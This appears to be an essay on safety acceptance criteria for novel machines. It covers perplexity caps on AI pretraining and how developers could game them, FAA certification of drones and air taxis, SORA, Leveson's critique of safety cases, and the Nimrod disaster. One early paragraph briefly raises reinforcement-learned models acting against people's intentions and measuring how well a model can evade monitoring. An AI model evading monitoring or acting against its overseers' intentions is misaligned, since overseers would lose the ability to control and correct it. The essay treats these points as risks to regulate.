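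Other evidence partly supports this criticism. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, though it would have caught the large gains in pretraining since. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open-weight reasoning models improve about half as fast at fixed perplexity as the best open-weight models do overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

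Kaplan's second criticism is that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. A milder version also works. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 3 and 1% of the tokens in the test contain a Z. If its developer trains it to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of one in three, the average loss rises by about 0.2 and the perplexity rises to about 3.65, although the model has lost only the use of the letter Z.

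An auditor would notice a missing letter. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that a company might make for honest reasons, such as a new training objective or a new way of splitting text into tokens. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities could be 3.5 and 2.7. Using a common test set and a common unit, such as loss per character, would solve much of this problem. A competent and independent referee would still have to decide whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

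The third criticism is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty tasks in this kind of training contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it honestly. He would keep loss as one measure but also measure how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

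Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a perplexity limit is easier to game than one would like, but harder to game than a promise to write "a viable safety case", because it sets a definite quantity. A developer with no fixed criterion can choose the tests, claims and standard of proof that suit its model, and nobody can show that it broke a rule.

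### Which criteria survive the objection

The gaming objection is strongest against measures that are remote from the harm and easy for the developer to shift, such as perplexity and disengagements. It is much weaker against a limit on the harm itself. Short of fraud, for example, an employer can lower a worker's radiation dose only by exposing that worker less. The employer can still share the job among more workers, so that each stays under the limit while the total dose stays the same. This is one reason British law keeps the ALARP duty on top of the dose limits.

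Koopman's other complaint, that a total can hide who gets hurt, applies more to limits on harm. A regulator can address it by adding criteria, such as a separate limit for pedestrians. Each added criterion makes the standard harder to satisfy by accident, but it also makes compliance harder to prove, because deaths in any one group are rarer than deaths overall.

Evidence criteria vary more in how easily developers can game them. A requirement for 299 clean trials is easy to game if the developer picks the conditions, since it can choose easy ones, such as clear water. It is much harder if an independent tester picks the conditions after the developer has frozen the design. A requirement for a guard that stops the robot one metre from the racks is harder still, because an inspector can test the guard.

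Developers also gain little from gaming a figure if meeting it is not enough. A licensee that meets ONR's basic safety level, for example, must still show that the risk is ALARP. But a minimum of this kind gives developers much less certainty. The pond robot's makers would know what would fail but would still have to guess what would pass.

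## The view that criteria should be agreed project by project, as in aviation

A regulator that cannot write criteria for a whole class of new machines may still be able to write them for one machine. Before testing starts, it can agree in writing with the developer what the design must achieve in its intended use and how the developer will show this. The terms could differ from one machine to the next. For the pond robot, ONR and the licensee might agree on 299 tank trials without a failure, with the software frozen, the water at a specified murkiness and an independent tester choosing the routes.

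Aviation authorities have agreed criteria project by project for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has detailed published rules for ordinary aeroplanes and helicopters, but manufacturers keep designing aircraft that those rules were not written for.

### How the FAA and an applicant reach agreement

When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, the FAA works out which of its rules apply. If most of the rules fit, it keeps them and writes special conditions for the features they don't cover. For example, one rule for large aeroplanes defines a rolling manoeuvre by how far the ailerons (hinged surfaces on the wings) deflect. With electronic controls, a computer sets the deflection, so the rule no longer fits. The FAA's *Q3 2025 Transport Airplane Issues List and Release Notes* (2025) describes a special condition that defines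 the manoeuvre by the movement of the pilot's controls instead. A special condition may only restore the level of safety that the existing rules intended. The FAA can't use one to tighten the standard for ordinary features.

The FAA can treat an aircraft as a special class when no published set of standards suits it as a whole. It then sets airworthiness criteria for that one design, using existing rules where they are appropriate and adding new ones that it judges to provide equal safety.

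In both cases the FAA and the applicant work out the details in documents known as issue papers. The FAA's guide for applicants, *Issue Paper Process* (2014), describes several kinds. The G-1 paper sets out the certification basis, the complete list of requirements for the design. The G-2 paper contains a checklist that pairs each requirement with a means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that the requirement is met, such as a test or analysis. A novel method usually needs its own issue paper, unlike one that already appears in the FAA's published guidance.

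An issue paper goes through four stages. FAA staff describe the problem, then state the FAA's position. The applicant replies, and the FAA normally includes the reply word for word. Finally, the FAA writes a conclusion. It tries to get the applicant's agreement first but can conclude without it. An applicant that still disagrees has to bring new information to reopen the argument.

The certification basis sets out what the aircraft must achieve, which mostly concerns the risk criterion. The developer learns the evidence criterion, and therefore what will pass, only when the FAA approves the conclusion of the paper on means of compliance. For a novel design, this can be years later.

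An approved conclusion does not fully bind the FAA. Its staff can propose new issue papers at any time before the final certificate, and can reopen an old one if a new issue comes up. They can also refuse a certificate because of an unsafe feature that nobody had anticipated. But the developer has a written requirement, with reasons, and the FAA has to say what is new if it wants to change it. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) reports that before issue papers existed, staff handled such matters in conversations and letters, and that many disagreements went unnoticed until late in the project.

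### A delivery drone

In October 2017, Amazon applied for a type certificate for the MK27 (later the MK27-2), an 89-pound electric delivery drone. The FAA had no general airworthiness standards for drones, so it used the special-class route and developed a process called durability and reliability testing. The manufacturer flies the finished design for a required number of hours in the conditions it will meet in service, and the FAA judges the whole aircraft by the result instead of analysing each component.

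The process is only for drones that the FAA considers low-risk. They must stay below 400 feet and away from open-air crowds, with no more than 20 drones per pilot, and their kinetic energy must not exceed 25,000 foot-pounds. The MK27-2 has about 14,000 foot-pounds at its top cruising speed of 60 knots.

In November 2020 the FAA published proposed criteria for ten drones from ten companies, including Amazon's MK27-2. After 27 people and organisations commented on the criteria for Amazon's drone, the FAA issued the final version in January 2022. *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) requires the MK27-2's test flights to include the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and number of drones per pilot. The drone must complete all of them without crashing, losing control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside the recovery area. Once an aircraft has begun testing,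 the company must report every flight it makes. This stops a developer from quietly discarding bad runs, as the pond robot's developer could when nobody had fixed the criterion first.

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA to let a company keep counting its hours after a failure if it had found and fixed the cause. The FAA did not adopt the suggestion and told another commenter that no percentage of failures was acceptable.

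This is a severe test for the developer. If the required total is 1,000 hours, completing them without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate no worse than about one in 334 hours. A drone that fails on average once in 2,000 hours is six times better than that, yet it has a 39% chance of at least one failure during the test (1 − e^−0.5). A small company, unlike a large one, may not be able to afford to try again.

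The published criteria do not specify the 1,000 hours or any other number. The applicant and the FAA agree on the number through issue papers, as part of the means of compliance, which depends on the planned operations. The FAA says only that a drone spraying crops in the countryside will need fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. One commenter asked for more detail on how operations affect the required hours, so that all applicants could be sure of equal treatment. The FAA explained its reasoning but gave no figures.

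Some of the missing detail is available elsewhere. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), an industry standard, calls for manufacturers to use at least three aircraft and keep the design fixed throughout. But according to its reference list, the FAA's own document on means of compliance is available only to applicants.

Matternet, whose M2 drone carries medical supplies and other small packages, was the first company to finish. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* dates the M2's final criteria to 25 February 2022. The type certificate followed in September, after what Matternet (2022) described as a four-year evaluation with thousands of flights. The FAA had no noise rule for such an aircraft when Matternet presented it for certification, so the agency's *Noise Certification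 Standards* for the M2 apply to that model alone.

An exemption let Matternet make paid deliveries in the United States from 2019 while the FAA evaluated the design. Matternet could therefore gain the experience needed for approval before it was approved, but only through a temporary permission outside the certification process.

### Air taxis and the change of route in 2022

An air taxi carries people, so the FAA cannot use the lenient assumptions it makes for small drones. Joby Aviation, a Californian company, applied in late 2018 for a certificate for the JAS4-1, an electric aircraft for a pilot and four passengers. Its propellers tilt so it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane.

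At first the process worked as intended. In May 2020 Joby became the first company in the field to sign a G-1 certification basis, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases First eVTOL Certification Basis For Comment* (2022). The FAA planned to treat the aircraft as a small aeroplane and add special conditions for its unusual features. In the spring of 2022 it decided instead to certify winged air taxis as "powered lift". It had no general airworthiness standards for that category, so, as The Air Current reported, each model needed its own special-class criteria.

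The FAA published proposed criteria for Joby's JAS4-1 in November 2022 and the final version, *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024), in March 2024. The criteria for the M001, an air taxi from Joby's competitor Archer Aviation, became final later that year, almost four years after Joby signed its first agreement.

| | Amazon MK27-2 | Matternet M2 | Joby JAS4-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | October 2017 | about 2018 | about November 2018 |
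| Proposed criteria published | November 2020 | November 2020 | November 2022 |
| Final criteria published | January 2022 | February 2022 | March 2024 |
| Time from application to final criteria | 51 months | about 3½ years | about 64 months |

It is hard to say how much the change of route delayed Joby. In November 2022 the company still expected the FAA to finish approving its means of compliance by the end of the year, which suggests that much of the technical work had survived. But the change showed every other applicant that a signed certification basis could still be revised.

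In the title of a 2023 report on the episode, the Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed "regulatory gaps and lack of consensus" for holding up the FAA's progress. The Air Current summarised the report as an account of conflict within the FAA over how to certify these aircraft, so the applicants were negotiating with an agency that had not yet settled its own position.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found further problems in 2026, including stalled work on standards for electric propulsion. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reported that in July 2025 two of the FAA's certification branches together needed eight more staff with electric propulsion experience. FAA officials told the GAO that the shortage was not delaying certification, but Beta Technologies, another manufacturer, warned investors that the availability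 of FAA staff could affect its schedule.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee said at a December 2025 hearing that nobody yet had a type-certificated air taxi. Executives at the hearing complained that the FAA had still not identified the standards for novel designs.

The delay shows that the project-by-project method needs a regulator with one settled view of the law and enough specialists to hold several long technical conversations at once. It does not prove that the method failed. These are new aircraft that will carry passengers over cities, and the FAA has reason to be careful after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and led the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) to commission an outside review of its certification process. A fixed general rule might have taken just as long to write.

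### What first applicants pay for

The best evidence on what the process is like for participants comes from a university team that the FAA sponsored. For ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), the team sat in on meetings between the FAA and several drone manufacturers for 23 months. The FAA initially estimated that durability and reliability certification would take 90 days. After two and a half years, as far as the team knew, only a few companies had reached the flight tests, which come roughly halfway through the process.

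Some of the trouble was administrative. The FAA reassigned project managers repeatedly, and reviews of a single document could last more than three months. When the FAA changed its template, companies rewrote papers it had already accepted. A late demand for detailed drawings of every bought-in part was a hardship for several firms because their suppliers would not release them.

The criteria changed too. The FAA had planned to base the required flight hours on the population density below the drone, then switched to the operating environment as a whole. The switch made sense because a drone might cross a crowded city along an empty strip of parkland, or fly over an industrial district where hardly anyone lives but thousands work during the day. The agency also narrowed the certificate from the entire system to the aircraft alone, and used minimum specifications and operating approvals to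 cover the control station and other ground equipment. Both changes probably improved the criteria, but they also upset budgets and test plans that companies had based on the earlier version.

Some applicants dropped out because of the time and money involved. ASSURE observed that firms with a background in conventional aviation coped better, but most firms in the study had none. The FAA's rules add to this difference, since a matter that is routine for an experienced applicant may need an issue paper when a newcomer raises it. Later applicants may have an easier time, because the researchers did not follow any company to the end and the FAA had warned everyone that the process was new. There is slight evidence of this in the wait between proposed and final criteria, which was 14 to 16 months for the ten drones in the first batch and about 11 months for Wing's Hummingbird, whose proposed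 criteria came out in February 2023.

The benefit to later applicants depends on what the FAA publishes. Issue papers often contain trade secrets, so the agency shares them only with the applicant. The public can comment on special conditions and special-class criteria, as pilots' unions, helicopter operators and private citizens did in Amazon's case. But competitors and people under the flight path cannot find out how many hours of testing the FAA thought sufficient.

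The FAA has a way of turning private agreements into public criteria. When it issues identical papers to many applicants, its staff should treat that as a sign that the policy is mature enough to publish as guidance. It also regularly publishes a list of design features in large aeroplanes that are likely to need an issue paper or special condition. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) includes the effect of automatic flight controls on the loads on an aircraft's structure. Manufacturers used to need a special condition for this, but can now comply with a general rule.

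The *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act*, introduced in Congress in February 2026, is meant to speed this process up. It would require the FAA to publish standard timelines for the main steps of certification and to adopt documented criteria for creating issue papers and for converting recurring ones into policy (congress.wiki, 2026). The first applicant would still reach an individual agreement with the FAA, but later applicants would have firmer guidance to plan around.

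### Publishing the evidence that each level of risk requires

When the FAA consulted on Amazon's criteria, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked how they fitted with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The FAA declined to compare the two because SORA is used to approve an operation, not a design. But a developer using SORA learns what kind of proof it needs much earlier than under the FAA's process.

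JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the method. In version 2.5, the operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to look up a ground risk class in a table. A drone two metres across flying at 31 metres a second, like Amazon's, is in class 4 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. Over a suburb with fewer than 5,000, it is in class 6. The operator can lower the class with measures such as a parachute, then estimates the chance of meeting other aircraft. A second table combines the two risks into one of six assurance levels. If the air risk is low, the farmland flight is at level III and the suburban one at level V.

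Each level comes with a list of safety objectives and the robustness required for each. Robustness combines integrity, which is how much safety a measure provides, and assurance, which is how well the operator has shown it. For low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it has met the objective. For medium assurance, it needs supporting evidence, such as tests or operating experience, and for high assurance, a competent third party has to check the claim. A measure's robustness is the lower of its integrity and assurance levels, so an excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration has low robustness.

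This is close to a published evidence criterion, and an operator can look it up before buying a drone. Each higher level also cuts the permitted rate of loss of control roughly tenfold, from about once in 1,000 flight hours at level III to once in 100,000 at level V. An operator relying on failure-free flying alone would need about 3,000 hours for level III and 300,000 for level V, so a company can see at once that the suburban service will need a different kind of argument.

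The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which also runs a regulatory sandbox, adopted a British version of SORA for intermediate-risk drone operations in April 2025. The CAA therefore publishes graded requirements for evidence, while ONR, another British safety regulator, leaves the dutyholder and the inspector to settle what evidence is needed.

SORA requires operators to provide test evidence but often doesn't specify which tests, and an assessor still has to decide whether a particular set is good enough. It also relies on the fact that a small drone's size and speed, and the number of people underneath, give a fair idea of the harm a crash would do. The makers of the pond robot have no table like SORA's. A light, slow robot might do little harm in one corner of the pond but a great deal beside a fragile fuel rack.

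The FAA moved towards published criteria in August 2025, when it proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their pilot's line of sight. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would not need a type certificate, but would declare that its drone met industry standards the FAA had accepted as means of compliance. Operators would depend less on individual waivers and exemptions, and manufacturers would no longer each have to negotiate the same points. The FAA would also see less of the evidence before the drones flew.

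### Why learned components are difficult to fit in

Agreeing on a means of compliance requires a sound method of proof. For conventional aircraft software, the usual method is DO-178C, an industry standard under which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. A neural network that detects people on the ground has no such code to trace, and neither does the pond robot's classifier.

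Durability and reliability testing avoids this problem. EASA wanted the FAA to require a structured development process for the critical software in Amazon's drone, but the FAA refused because it intended to test the aircraft as a whole. A learned obstacle detector would therefore pass or fail together with the motors and the battery. That is reasonable if one failure in hundreds or thousands of hours is tolerable. But FAA guidance for airliners limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly three billion hours to prove it. For passenger aircraft, the regulator needs to know something about how the developer made the network.

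Engineers have proposed a "W-shaped" process as a means of compliance, which Flaherty describes for the uncrewed vehicle industry in *Getting to trust AI*. The developer first shows that the training data are accurate, plentiful and representative of the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. It then checks the training process and the trained network's performance on data it has not seen. Finally, it puts the network on the aircraft's computer and verifies that the network still has the same properties. All of these steps produce evidence that an inspector can examine, but nobody has established how to convert that evidence into a failure rate. A regulator that agreed to this process would therefore rely heavily on judgement about how much assurance good data provides.

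The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out an approach that starts with low-risk uses and separates "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it much easier to test, but it can still be consistently wrong. Flaherty reports that researchers used cheap coloured stickers to make the sign-recognition systems in popular cars miss real traffic signs or detect ones that did not exist.

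Freezing the software also has a drawback. EASA pointed out during the Amazon consultation that long flight tests would discourage design changes, and the FAA replied that it was still developing procedures for them. A company that improves its obstacle detector every month cannot repeat 1,000 hours of flying each time. If it stops improving the detector to keep its certificate, the drones in service may be less safe than they could be.

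An agreement between developer and regulator may also depend on suppliers who are not party to it. Neural networks that process camera images often need graphics processors, whose makers replace the design about every 18 months and treat much of the technical documentation as a trade secret. One such chip comes with 650 kilobytes of low-level code that controls its power supply, among other things. Aircraft developers cannot predict how this code will respond to heat or cold without the chip maker's help. A developer may therefore agree with the regulator to verify this hardware and then be unable to do it. Current advice is to use programmable chips whose workings can be inspected.

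EASA has gone further than the FAA towards writing general criteria for learned components. Its 2024 guidance set objectives for data, training and explanation of the system's outputs, and in November 2025 it began consulting on draft specifications that build on this work. EASA divides AI into three levels: systems that assist a person, those that work with a person as a team, and advanced automation. The 2024 guidance covered only the first two, and a robot that steers itself around a fuel pond would belong in the third.

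## The view that a developer's own argument is weak evidence under any criterion

Even when the FAA and a manufacturer have agreed on how to prove a design safe, the manufacturer runs most of the tests and writes up the results. Some safety engineers think this matters more than who sets the acceptance criterion or when. In their view, people who set out to argue that a system is safe will nearly always find reasons to think it is, and will believe them.

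An open criterion makes this easier, because a developer can choose between kinds of evidence as well as rerun trials that go badly. Suppose the pond robot is not safe enough, and its developer could study it in five ways, such as tank trials, simulation or analysis of the code. If each study has a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that the robot is safe, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The developer can then build the safety case around the favourable study. NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation*, a consultancy's essay, warns that under open goals "safe enough" can come to mean only what is easiest to measure. Naming one study in advance would reduce the chance of false reassurance to 20%, but the developer would still control how its staff carried out and described that study.

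### Leveson's criticism and her alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster. Many people at the time wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling, as Britain had. Leveson studied the idea and argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

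Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. In slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she wrote that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. Engineers whose task is to prove safety will focus on the evidence for it. She also wrote that most of the safety cases she had seen in the literature were incorrect, though the slides give no count.

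Leveson thinks the bias also affects the reviewers who might be expected to correct it. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she added that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument an applicant might choose. A European regulator had told her that his industry's systems were too complex for his staff to understand in detail, so they accepted the applicants' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

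The number of regulatory staff also matters. By Leveson's figures, Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or one for every 58. She expected an American safety case regime to have hardly any real oversight.

Leveson would rather have the regulator or customer prescribe the process. One of her models is MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that sets out tasks for finding hazards, removing or controlling them, and documenting the results. The developer decides how to carry out the tasks, but the customer approves the plan and so, in effect, settles much of what will count as evidence before the work starts.

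For the hazard analysis, she developed a method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Analysts first model who or what controls each part of the system, then work out which control actions would be dangerous and what could cause them. For the pond robot, "move forward" is dangerous when a fuel rack is close. The causes might include a misread image, a correct image that arrives two seconds late, or a crane driver who has moved something since the robot last checked. The analysts succeed by finding hazards, so any bias they have should at least be towards judging the system unsafe.

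According to Leveson's slides, an STPA study of a new American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. The result is impressive, although this is Leveson's account of her own method.

On the mailing list, Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, objected that developers can be selective under any regime. A record that a review took place is weak evidence that the review was good. Leveson replied that a required process is not open to confirmation bias, because the developer does not choose what to submit. It does remove that choice, but a developer can still carry out the required analysis half-heartedly and find few hazards, which is partly how Britain's best-known bad safety case failed.

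### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had finished the aircraft's safety case in March 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In his summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

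BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much work remained. The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology's report from the inquest, the team's former leader said the explosion risk had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

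The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod could have helped with its safety case, but they took no part and few knew that it existed. Many of those who did work on the safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Leveson overstates the review's conclusion in her slides, which cite it as having placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave also blamed design flaws dating back to 1969, budget cuts and years of reorganisation, and he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he still called safety cases "invaluable". But he shared Leveson's worry that they become self-fulfilling, since their writers argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He wanted the ministry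 to rename them "Risk Cases".

The Nimrod safety case also shows that stated criteria and a prescribed process are not enough. The team had risk categories, including "Tolerable", and a procedure for listing hazards and dealing with each one. The fatal hazard was on their list, but they had nobody who would read the analysis and refuse to accept it.

### How much evidence there is that safety cases work

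One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether another system would have done better. Leveson complained in 2014 that supporters had not collected evidence to compare the two approaches, and some supporters largely agree. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They add that, as with safety cases, nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective and worth their cost.

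Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work. If an industry averaged one every ten years before adopting safety cases, it would have a 14% chance (e^−2) of going the next twenty years without one even if safety cases made no difference. The technology, the workforce and the law would also change over those years. Andrew Rae of the University of York told the mailing list that he and a colleague had written a paper largely about whether anyone could determine, even in principle, which form of regulation works best.

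Leveson's paper nevertheless stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who as an HSE regulator helped develop Britain's offshore regime, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. But the HSE figures he pointed to began in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show what the regime changed.

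Wilkinson also criticised Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, which have an excellent record without safety cases. Detailed rules are much harder to write for oil platforms, which differ from one another and are run by many companies, than for a few classes of similar submarines run by one navy. Robots in old nuclear facilities have more in common with the platforms than with the submarines.

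Wilkinson thought Leveson had neglected the evidence in a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards, in some instances because a company had never before examined its operations so systematically. Opinion on safety culture was mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review dealt with perceived benefits, though, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry believed than of how many accidents the rules prevented.

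Later research has not filled the gap. *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification* (2014), by its own account the largest study of safety evidence at the time, ended with a call for more empirical work with practitioners. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* evaluated a programme in which nine British hospitals tried safety cases between 2011 and 2016. A case study like this can show how staff used the method, but it cannot easily separate the effect of the safety case from the effects of the rest of the programme.

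Reviewers would be easier to study than accidents. A researcher could plant errors in a safety case, give it to two groups of assessors, tell one group that the system has a good record, and count the errors each group finds. Rae proposed similar research in 2014 to learn which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much expecting the system to be safe affects their work. Published experiments that answer these questions are hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of serious flaws an inspector would catch.

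Both sides therefore rely mainly on plausible reasoning and a few well-documented failures. These justify doubt about a developer's unchecked argument, but they do not show that a prescribed process would produce safer machines.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the claim

Supporters of safety cases have tried to make the method more sceptical. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) addresses the criticisms by Haddon-Cave and Leveson, and recommends that a safety case also cover why the system might be unsafe. The usual tool for this is the defeater, a specific reason why part of the argument could be wrong.

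Suppose the developer claims that the pond robot always stops a metre short of a fuel rack, and cites 299 tank trials without a failure. One defeater is that the robot might not recognise a rack covered in sediment, which would make the claim false. Another is that the real pond is murkier than the tank, so even sound trial results may not support the claim. A third is that the sensor that recorded the distances might have been faulty, which would make the results themselves unreliable. The developer has to answer each defeater with new evidence, change the design, or admit that the doubt remains.

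*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) questioned 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used arguments of this kind to challenge a case. Published examples are scarcer. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases with no defeaters at all. It ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of the researchers' own for small drones, and sorted their defeaters into seven categories. The categories are useful as a prompt, but six arguments are too few to show which doubts matter most.

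Listing defeaters, which are specific doubts about a safety argument, can help an honest developer without any help from the regulator, because it may reveal a fault in time to fix it. The list is weaker evidence for anyone else, since the developer chooses which doubts to include. A developer that lists ten doubts and answers nine scores better (90%) than one that lists 40 and answers 32 (80%), but may have thought less hard. Someone outside the company has to add their own doubts and decide when the list is long enough.

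Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. In the simplest version, if a case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90% (0.99^10). The calculation covers only the claims in the case, so the result is the same even if the developer has forgotten a hazard, such as a crane swinging into the robot's path.

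Graydon and Holloway reviewed such techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give practitioners trustworthy results. The inventors had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. If a regulator demanded 90% confidence but left the method to the developer, the developer could pick whichever method gave the highest figure. The regulator would have to specify the method too, and nobody yet knows which one it should choose.

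### What an independent assessor needs

Wilkinson argues that a strong regulator can counter confirmation bias. He says the British and Australian offshore regimes depend on rigorous challenge by well-qualified officials, and that Leveson paid too little attention to this. His argument is reasonable where such officials exist, but Leveson's staffing figures give reason to question whether they do.

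Extra reviewers help less if they make the same assumptions. If BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ had each had an independent 70% chance of recognising the Nimrod's fire risk, all three would have missed it less than 3% of the time (0.3^3). But a reviewer who believes the aircraft is "safe anyway", or trusts that somebody else has read the reports, adds very little.

Reviewing a safety case is also slow and difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores whether language models could help with reviews, describes assessors searching for the argument in documents of several hundred pages, whose writers often assume the reader knows the system as well as they do. Some reviewers never assess the argument. Haddon-Cave recalled that a former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors checked whether a company was following its safety case but seldom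 asked whether the safety case was adequate.

An assessor can find arithmetic errors, missing hazards and faulty tests without any external standard. This is why ONR's demand that other people check finished software, as well as how its makers developed it, is valuable. But somebody must still decide whether what remains is good enough. If the developer has set the standard for that decision, the assessor can report only whether the case meets the developer's own standard.

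The ministry accepted 80 of the Nimrod review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's statement of December 2009, and agreed to set up an independent airworthiness authority. Yet *MASSC Issue 3*, the military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, leaves the decision on what is "acceptably safe" to the duty holder who operates the aircraft. The duty holder must confirm that the risks are ALARP and weigh the remaining risk against the reward. This moves the decision from the manufacturer to someone who understands the flying but also has missions to complete. A nuclear licensee that needs its pond surveyed is in much the same position.

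An independent tester could correct for this by writing down, before the robot's trials begin, which results would count against it. The licensee could also agree in advance not to use the robot if any of those results occurred. ONR would not have to write a general rule about what it would accept from other machines.

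## Can enough evidence be assembled without a stated target? Robots on nuclear sites

The developer and the licensee have to decide what evidence to collect before anyone can judge a safety case. People who want regulators to state criteria in advance think this is guesswork until somebody has said how much evidence is enough, while those who prefer open goals think a competent engineer can work out what is needed from the hazards. The fullest public attempt to do so is the safety case that Anderson and Dennis wrote for their hypothetical pond robot. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on it, but no inspector had to accept or reject it.

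### The hazards in the pond

The work starts with a list of what could go wrong. The danger depends on where the robot works and what it does there, so analysing the robot alone is not enough. The list has to cover both normal operation and faults, at every stage of the robot's life.

Anderson and Dennis name four hazards. The propellers could splash pond water, the robot could break down where nobody can retrieve it, hydrogen at the surface could explode, or the robot could run into the pond's structure or contents. The first three hazards would be much the same with a remote-controlled boat. Autonomy makes the most difference to collisions, so the safety case concentrates on those. It uses placeholders for several documents that a real project would have.

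The licensee must also compare the robot with other ways of doing the survey, such as a remote-controlled vehicle, and show that its choice reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Anderson and Dennis assume that such a comparison has already found an autonomous robot to be necessary. This is a big assumption, since an inspector might well begin by asking why the job needs AI at all. One answer they suggest is that trying out a prototype may have long-term benefits that outweigh its disadvantages for the immediate task.

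They then estimate, from experience of this kind of environment, that a collision would give a dose of less than 2 mSv. That is below the lowest band in ONR's table of accident risks and less than most people in Britain receive in a year. They think the same precautions would be enough for any dose up to 20 mSv. A real licensee would replace the 2 mSv estimate with one based on its own pond.

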